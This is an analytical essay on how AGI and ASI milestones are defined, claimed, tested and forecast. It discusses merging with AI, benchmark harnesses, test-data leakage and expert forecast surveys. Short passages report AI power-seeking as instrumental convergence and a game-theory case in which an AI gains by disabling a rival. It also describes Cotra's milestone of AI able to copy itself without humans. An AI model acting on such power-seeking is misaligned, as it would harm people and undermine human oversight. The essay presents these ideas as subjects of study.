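Most people who favour merging care more about what happens to humans than about making AI more capable. Ball worries that people will lose their primacy if they don't try to keep pace with AI. The objection that a merged person would add nothing to an ASI's performance is true, but it doesn't address this concern. She could be slower and less accurate than the ASI, and including her would still be worthwhile because she would have a say in what happens. Similarly, the owner of a bakery may want to choose her own recipes even if a manager would choose more profitable ones.

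It is less clear that merging would give her that say. Shimel describes a proposal by the Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster for people and AI to do research together so that both become more capable. He says this requires people to understand the process, have authority over it and be able to redirect it in practice, and that someone who clicks "approve" on decisions made at machine speed does not have meaningful control. The bakery owner who always defers to the AI also lacks meaningful control.

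She could keep control by deciding what the business is for and leaving the details to the AI. For example, she might decide to stay open in a poor neighbourhood and let the AI work out how to afford it. She wouldn't need to be better than the AI at anything, and she wouldn't obviously need a brain implant, since owners have always directed managers by talking to them. The strongest argument for merging is that it might let her understand plans that would otherwise be too complicated for her to judge.

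A closer connection can also give the technology more influence over the person. In Altman's own examples, phones and social media direct people, and he admitted he had a very hard time resisting them. Ball imagines an AI that could express a user's desires better than she can. An AI that understood her desires that well might also be able to change them without her noticing. It would then be hard to tell whether the merged person was pursuing her own goals.

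The owner of the hardware would have power over her too. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers on which digital minds run, and predicts that the very rich would keep everyone else out. The prediction is speculative, but the question of ownership applies even if everyone has access. If half of someone's thinking ran on rented servers, the company that ran them could raise the price or alter the software. Ball wants stronger legal protection for data about what goes on in people's minds, and asks how warrants and subpoenas should apply to it.

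Competition may be the hardest problem. Ball hopes people will be able to refuse to merge, but he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, and thinks governments will probably have to protect the people who opt out. The people who do merge face the same problem. If an AI works better without a slow human component, a company that removes the human will outcompete one that doesn't. People who merged to keep their influence would then need legal protection too. So agency is a good reason to want a merger, but merging alone would not secure it.

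### When people and machines would have merged

Kurzweil, quoted by ZME Science, said that the Singularity will occur "when we merge our brain with the cloud". This criterion is fairly clear for one person, but not for humanity. It might be met when a single volunteer has a powerful implant, or only when most of the world's population does. If one person in a million had an implant, that would be about 8,000 people, and everyone else could live much as before. The criterion also needs to specify a minimum increase in intelligence. Kurzweil predicts a millionfold increase, which nobody knows how to measure.

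The gradual versions are harder to date. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", as Torres reports. Torres agrees that it has begun and regards it as a threat. In 2017 Hudson was fairly convinced that it hadn't, and was more interested in which signs would show that it had. Torres notes that even the stone tools of *Homo habilis* could count as enhancements of the human body. By that standard, merging began roughly two million years ago and can't be a stage of AI development.

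A narrower test is whether people depend on AI. Torres suggests that students who rely on AI for their thinking might experience its loss as a serious but reversible form of brain damage. As evidence, Torres reports that two-thirds of a class of 350 raised their hands when asked whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment. This is weak evidence of how many students depend on AI, because they could all have had the same classmate in mind. Dependence also isn't specific to merging, since many people couldn't do their jobs without glasses but few would say they had merged with them.

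Bouzid expects people to realise that the convergence has already happened without having seen it arrive. Gradual change may feel like that, but this account gives people no way to check a claim that the stage has begun.

Some forms of merger would be unmistakable. Torres distinguishes technologies that improve people's lives as humans from those that would turn them into something else. An uploaded mind, which runs on a computer without a body, might share memories and personality traits with others until they were no longer distinct individuals. Altman has called uploading the "full-on-crazy version", and Torres treats it as Altman's real aim. Torres's criticism applies well to uploading but much less to the headsets Ball has in mind.

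Merging could also reduce the number of minds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes the debate for overlooking this possibility, which science fiction has explored for decades. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", for example, two lovers swap bodies and eventually become one digital being. amelia finds this future attractive as long as people can choose, and speculates that repeated mergers might bring the number of separate beings closer to one. The phrase "people have merged with AI" could therefore describe a world of eight billion people wearing headsets or a world with a single mind.

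| Version of the merger | What would count as arrival | Must it follow ASI? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reliance on AI, one of the forms in Altman | No agreed sign, and he thinks it has begun | No |
| A direct link between brain and cloud, as in Kurzweil | A working link that greatly increases a person's intelligence, in a stated share of the population | No, though he expects superhuman AI to help build it |
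| Merging as a way to keep AI safe, as in the Lifeboat Foundation post | Human and artificial minds developing together, with no stated threshold | No, and it may be needed sooner |
| Digitised people joining an ASI, as in amelia | A human mind becoming part of the ASI | Yes, because the ASI has to exist first |

Most versions of convergence don't have to follow ASI because they describe how closely people and AI are connected, whereas AGI and ASI describe how capable AI is. Someone could have an implant that connected her to a mediocre chatbot, and an ASI could exist in a world without implants. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a scale separate from capability for a similar reason. Merger would also make more sense as a separate scale than as the step above ASI.

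### Different AI systems approaching the same limit

If there is a highest possible level of ability, systems from different developers might all end up close to it. In theory that level is Universal AI, the perfect learner that nobody can build. Physics, energy and time would keep real machines below that level.

On a hypothetical scale, the practical limit is 100 points and ASI begins at 60. Two systems start at 40 and 70, and each closes half of its remaining distance to the limit every year.

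| Year | Weaker system | Stronger system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 2 | 85 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 0.9 |

Neither system ever reaches 100, so a definition of convergence has to specify how close they must get. If both must come within two points of the limit, they converge in year 5, well after they became ASIs. This definition fits a stage later than ASI because, as long as the limit is far above the ASI threshold, a system can't get close to the limit without passing that threshold earlier or in the same jump. Similar scores aren't enough, since rival chatbots can be equally good while both are far below the limit.

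The example assumes that progress slows as the systems improve. Shimel describes how the gap between systems could instead grow at first, because a developer whose AI is the best at improving AI could keep extending its lead. If two systems start level and one improves by 60% a year while the other improves by 50%, the first will be almost twice as capable after ten years. The gap would narrow only after the leader came near the limit and slowed down.

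They could also stop at different levels of capability. Shimel summarises Nathan Lambert's argument that AI will help to improve AI, but that much of the potential gain will be lost because AI agents repeat one another's work, tests give incomplete information, and computing power and energy remain scarce. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computers might therefore level off sooner, for reasons unrelated to the laws of physics. In the last of Shimel's six destinations, improvement may slow down, branch or change form without reaching a final state.

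Recognising that AI had reached convergence would be very difficult. If every leading system stopped improving for two years, developers might have reached the limit, or they might be short of chips. Testers already have trouble measuring ability above the human level, and to confirm convergence they would also need to know that nothing better was possible. Mathematicians can prove this for some narrow tasks. For example, they know to a close approximation the minimum number of comparisons needed, in the worst case, to sort a long list by comparing pairs of items, but nobody has a comparable proof for running a company.

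### Whether equal ability means equal goals

Two equally capable systems need not have the same goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Universal AI illustrates this, because someone else has to decide what earns it a reward. If two identical systems were rewarded for the profits of rival bakeries, they would be equally capable but would compete for every customer. Shimel makes the more general point that even if mathematics can define an ideal decision-maker, it can't settle whose objectives that decision-maker should pursue.

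Instrumental convergence is a separate idea. Carlsmith explains in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that AI systems with different aims might all seek power because it is useful for so many goals.

Goals could still become similar in practice. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, but calls the orthogonality thesis "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about ASI descended from large language models. It argues that such an ASI would carry the deep structure of human values, and that complex adaptive systems tend toward cooperation. On this view, the real danger comes during the transition, when people could use narrow AI to concentrate power.

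If the claim about human values is right, the systems would have similar goals because they share an origin, not because they are equally capable. Two mediocre language models would also have similar goals, while an ASI built another way might not share them. Shared human values may not produce agreement either, since people all have them and still fight over land, money and religion.

The claim about cooperation has some support from game theory, but cooperation doesn't require shared goals. Suppose two AI systems each gain 3 points in every round in which they cooperate. If one cheats, it gains 5 points once, and after that they distrust each other and each gain only 1 point a round. When there is always a 90% chance of another round, a system can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from cheating, so even rivals do better by working together. When the chance is 20%, it can expect 3.75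 points from cooperating and 5.25 from cheating. A system that could put its rival permanently out of action would be closer to the second case, because it would not have to face the rival again.

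## Testing a claim that a threshold has been crossed

Nobody can test for a convergence stage until its supporters agree on what it is. Several people claimed in 2026 that AI had reached AGI, and these claims are more specific. Each combines a definition of AGI with some evidence, and either can be wrong.

### Seven checks

It helps to examine a claim in this order, because the evidence is hard to judge until the definition is clear:

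1. Find the definition. It should specify the tasks, the people in the comparison and the required level of performance.
2. Check whether anyone fixed the definition before seeing the results. Someone who already knows what a system can do can easily write a definition that fits it.
3. Look at the whole capability profile, including whatever the announcement leaves out.
4. Check the success rate. A system that did something once may fail the next nine times.
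5. Find out what tools and scaffolding the system had. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages what it remembers.
6. Check for leaked test data. A model that saw the answers during training may only be recalling them.
7. Ask who ran the test, and who chose which results to publish.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* sets the terms of its test in advance. A researcher there picked tasks from their own job, such as moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI passes a task only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice. It must work alone, except on one task where it gets two rounds of comments. The same person sets and marks the tasks, but readers can at least see what a pass would mean.

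*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, lists what its writer would probably have expected of AGI in 2018, such as novel reasoning and planning, and concludes that the models released that month qualify. Because the list was written after two weeks of using those models, it is weaker evidence than one written in 2018 would have been. The post also uses the phrase "minimum viable AGI" and accepts that people often expect more of AGI, including continual learning and a robot body.

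### How reliability moves a threshold

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the AI may take much less. SmarterX (2026), a marketing company's blog, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate.

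METR also estimates horizons at 80% success, which are shorter. How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A simple model is:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and β sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The table uses an *h* of five hours and two invented values of β. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success when β is 1 and cuts them by about a third when β is 0.6.

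| Required success rate | Longest task if β = 1 | Longest task if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 8 seconds |

The same system can be said to do "five-hour tasks" or "half-hour tasks", depending on the success rate required. The right standard depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate can be enough for a programmer who can recognise a working program at once, since three independent attempts give her an 87.5% chance of getting one. A bakery that labels cakes nut-free needs a much higher rate, because a single wrong label could seriously harm a customer with an allergy.

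In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, investors at Sequoia Capital quoted in *Well, That Happened Fast*, declared that AGI had arrived in the form of agents that work on long tasks. They assumed that METR's horizons would double every seven months, and predicted that agents would "reliably" do a full day's expert work by 2028. The quoted passage gives no success rate for "reliably", and the date depends heavily on which rate is used. Starting from five hours in late 2025, the 50% horizon would reach an eight-hour day in about five months. If the 80% horizon started at 30 minutes, it would need four doublings, or 28 months, which fits 2028. If the 95% horizon started at two minutes, it would reach eight hours around mid-2030.

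According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon on software tasks looked clearly too conservative by early March. Faster doubling brings all these dates closer together, but it doesn't settle which success rate to require.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, notes that they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier includes olympiad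 gold medals and PhD-level problems, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that the best language models have reached the expert tier, and that few people would reach the superhuman tier.

People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues make their main argument, that the same standard should apply to machines, and say that people already demand more of current models than of each other.

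Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence shifts during their argument. They define it by what humans can do, and Daniel Story, commenting on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that some of this involves controlling a body. Yet they dismiss that requirement as biased towards humans. Their use of "a human" has a similar problem. They compare models with individuals because no individual can do almost everything that people can do. But someone who can't do payroll can usually learn it over a few months at work, and a model that keeps no new long-term memories cannot learn it in the same way.

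Other people answered the title question differently because they understood it differently. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He runs a company that sells such systems, so he had little commercial reason to play down their abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

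In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that definitions based on economic value or test scores came later. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already concerned what AI could do in industry and war. Marcus had co-written the ten-domain definition the year before the comment, so he at least did not invent a standard in response to it. GPT-5 fell well short of that definition.

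The three tiers of evidence also concentrate on what models do well. They omit, for example, GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared such gaps to neurological conditions like Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and did not think they would stop someone from being generally intelligent. That seems right, but a person with severe amnesia would struggle to run a bakery alone, so the gap matters a great deal if the definition is about work.

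Both sides accept that models make confident mistakes, but Chen and colleagues reply that people do too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. The difference is practical as well as psychological, because a worker who knows when she is unsure can ask for help. Newer models may be better at recognising their own uncertainty.

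Critics also suspect that good test scores come partly from training on the tests or similar material. Chen and colleagues answer that current models can solve new, unpublished mathematics problems. The models can't have copied those answers, but they may have trained on very similar problems. The Turing test has a different weakness. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. Since GPT-4.5 is not more human than those people, the test must be measuring how human someone seems in a text conversation.

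The economic evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 showing that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but these can't show what models could do in 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades. Productivity could therefore grow slowly for years after AGI arrived, so such estimates are weak evidence here.

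Some critics reject judging intelligence by behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, a theory that defines mental states by what they do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, used an old counterexample to argue that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. A large enough look-up table, though far too big to build, could contain a good reply to every possible message, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

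Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. He thinks language models fail this test because predicting the next token, a short piece of text, is a sufficient explanation of what they do. This standard seems too strict, because people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Vannacci exempts humans by treating them as the source of the concept, but under his standard an engineer could still never build an AGI whose workings she fully understood.

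These objections matter if AGI means having a mind like ours. Most published definitions are based on what a system can do, and under them the mechanism matters only if it makes the system fail in new situations. Testers can look for such failures directly.

*Well, That Happened Fast* presents the *Nature* Comment as the journal's own declaration that AGI is here. A Comment gives its writers' opinion, and this one surveyed other people's results. *Nature* also published critical replies.

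### Claude Opus 4.5 and a self-sufficient AI population

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed with Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. She gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something it couldn't yet do.

One failure at running a vending machine can't show that AI falls short of a definition based on "most" economically valuable work, since very few people do that job for a living. Her explanation of the failure is more important because the weaknesses she described would affect a large share of paid work. She thought AI agents beat experts at one-off tasks but still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and so did worse on long, open-ended projects. The METR estimate supports her, because a system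 that fails half of its five-hour tasks is hard to trust with a month-long task unsupervised.

Praise from the company's own employees is less useful. Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic employee quoted by SmarterX, wrote that Opus 4.5 was "as much AGI as I ever hoped for". He presumably knew the model well, but his employer was selling it, and other people can't test the model against his hopes.

Test data can leak into a model's training material, as happened with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its technical report on the model, first included scores from the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, an abstract reasoning test, and stated that the model had trained only on the public training set. A correction explained that the training material had come from both public sets. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. Readers could not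 have discovered the problem from the original scores.

Cotra thought the argument about whether AGI had arrived was not very interesting, because the term is so vague. She proposed a different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips, put up buildings and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

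This definition leaves much less room for interpretation than "most cognitive tasks". It depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power grid, but if people still did the repairs, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work soon after they can. Using the milestone makes her disagreement with anyone who expects a long delay explicit.

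A claim that AI is self-sufficient would be hard to verify, since nobody can run the full test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do some jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests weaker versions, based on how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people need expertise of their own. Investigators could test these in part, for example by seeing how long a chip factory keeps running with half its staff.

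### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score takes account of how many actions the player uses compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives the model headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

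The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose what to write in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness worked that July. After each action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model could no longer see the reasoning behind its earlier moves. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest parts too.

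The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The Provider Adapter score therefore measures the model together with that memory system, while the Standard score measures how well the model performs under the same restrictions as other models.

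| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters because Astra scored far higher with the better memory system and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had made this comparison itself. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which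 is still a very large improvement.

It isn't obvious which harness is right for testing a claim about AGI. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But people keep their train of thought between moves, so a harness that deletes the model's puts it at an unusual disadvantage. Any developer can use the memory features in OpenAI's adapter, and Burnell and colleagues would count such built-in tools as part of the system. On that view, 99.9% is a fair score for the whole system, as long as nobody attributes it to the model alone.

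Other harnesses make the score even harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents ran the test itself and has a product to promote, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a weaker model can match Astra with the right harness, and a near-perfect score is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

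Full marks also differ from average human performance. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but not every person does. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's scores come from a separate, semi-private set, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but even 62.7% may be above the human average. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

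ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra met the human standard for efficiency in actions, but not in energy or money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, and estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Testing a model on unpublished games reduces the risk that it has practised on them. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one competition entrant found results on the public games an unreliable guide to leaderboard scores. OpenAI used the public games in its July experiment, in which changing the memory settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

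ARC Prize ran both Astra tests and published the scores at every effort level, which makes those scores more trustworthy than a company's selected results. According to TNW, an OpenAI draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the live page gave 99.99%. *Fortune* found that five other launch figures changed after publication, including a rate of false statements that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said late changes are routine and suggested that companies explain them.

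ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. In independent tests described by TNW, Astra improved on long office tasks but got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

### Moving the goalposts

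When AI passes a test, some people decide that the test never mattered. This complaint is common, and it appears in the titles of a 2024 statistics blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. If people always replace a test as soon as a machine passes it, no machine can qualify.

The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains that chess and the bar exam are attractive tests because they are self-contained and easy to mark. For the same reason, a system can often pass them using methods that don't work elsewhere.

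It is reasonable to trust a test less after learning that less general systems can often pass it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is an AGI, and that a real AGI would pass the test 90% of the time. If only 5% of less general systems would pass, a pass raises the chance that the system is an AGI to 67%. If 60% of them would pass, it raises the chance to only 14%. People once thought chess was more like the first kind of test, but programs that could do nothing except play chess showed that it was more like the second.

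Anyone who replies that the test is a bad measure of general ability needs evidence that systems without general ability can pass it. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which was good evidence that playing chess well doesn't require general ability. It would be circular to argue that a test must be bad because an AI passed it and AI isn't intelligent.

ARC Prize had set out the limits of its test in advance, so it was not changing its standard in response to Astra. It had wrongly expected that AI would still need more actions than people even once AI could solve the games, and it acknowledged the mistake. It now plans harder benchmarks, which is reasonable for an organisation that studies the remaining gap between AI and people. But anyone who keeps producing new tests should also be willing to say what result would persuade them that the gap had closed.

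People who announce AGI can also change its definition to make it easier to meet. For example, "minimum viable AGI" is an easier target than AGI with continual learning. Cotra observes that the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down", because recent systems are fairly general and fairly intelligent.

Writing a test down in advance prevents much of this, but the wording has to be precise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, she decided she had been wrong, then found the answer more ambiguous than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence). A proof might be good enough for such a journal months before any editor accepts it, so a prediction like this should specify whether quality or acceptance counts, and who will decide.

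## Reading and comparing forecasts

Cotra had trouble scoring her prediction about mathematics journals because she hadn't specified which event would settle it. Forecasts of AGI and ASI often have the same fault, and some run for decades. Two people can agree about the technology and still give dates twenty years apart if one is forecasting a chatbot that passes certain exams and the other is forecasting a machine that could replace every worker.

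### What to look for in a forecast

Reading a forecast starts with finding the event it predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a human. A footnote instead defines the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 95th percentile in every job could meet the first definition but not the second.

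A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The institute requires more than half of its panellists to agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need to test an AI in every occupation, but a system could meet the definition before most panellists agree that it does. The panel may also end before the question is settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey, while this question runs until 2100.

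Forecasts of what a panel will think are also easy to misread. Suppose 100 panellists each predict that 30 of them will one day say AI progress was rapid. The average answer is 30%, but that isn't a 30% chance of rapid progress, since every panellist may be certain that most of the panel will say it was slow. A comment under the same post thanks the institute for revising an earlier report after a similar error. The AGI question is safer because each answer is the probability that a majority will agree.

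Many forecasts come with conditions that headlines tend to leave out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research next year if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A newspaper that reported 50% without the condition would mislead its readers, even though she gave that number.

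Forecast dates can differ by years depending on who is asked. The institute asked when an AI would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. When that survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest such tasks were about an hour and a half long, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts' date of 2030 now requires progress to slow down a lot.

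Asking the same people the same question again is the best way to find out whether their opinions have changed. The institute did this with a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, on which level 8 is the technology of a century and level 9 that of a millennium. Over nine months, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes of this size would be hard to interpret if different people had answered the second time.

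### Five forecasts compared

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two well-known questions about AGI. "Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a text conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car from its instructions, so it needs some control of a robot.

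The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a much narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

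| Forecast | Event | Condition | Who and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of mostly academic tests | Someone runs the tests and announces the result | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | The same | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
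| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | AGI exists before 2100 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Not clearly stated | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |

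Averaging these dates would make no sense because they refer to different milestones. The Automated Coder might be unable to do a bookkeeper's job, and the first Metaculus system could pass all its tests and still be unable to hold any job. Someone could therefore believe the first, second and last rows without contradiction.

The condition on the last row has changed since April. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an August report from the same group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

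### The chance of AGI by 2050

The institute's median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median arrival year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A median of 2050 means a 50% chance by that year, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
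|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057. So a reader who takes "median 2050" to mean a 50% overall chance of AGI by 2050 will place the 50% point about seven years too early.

These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. The two invented panels below both have medians of 80% for AGI before 2100 and 50% for AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Each cell is the product of one person's two answers.

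| Panellist | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% × 40% = 32% | 80% × 60% = 48% |
| B | 95% × 50% = 47.5% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% |
| C | 60% × 55% = 33% | 60% × 30% = 18% |
| Median of the results | 33% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. The error would be small if everyone roughly agreed, but LEAP's panellists don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the error by multiplying each person's numbers before taking the median.

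This result conflicts with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI is harder to achieve than the institute's AGI because it covers physical tasks and must be cheaper than human workers, so a group with consistent views would expect it later. But the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, about a decade before the LEAP experts reach 50% for the easier milestone. Part of the difference may be that AI Impacts asked only whether the machines would be feasible, while the institute requires a product on sale and a majority of its panel to agree.

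### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts also tested the effect of wording. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain as a considered view about technology. Earlier questions may have contributed to it. Before the researchers were asked about all occupations, they considered several particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem more distant than thinking about "tasks"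 in general.

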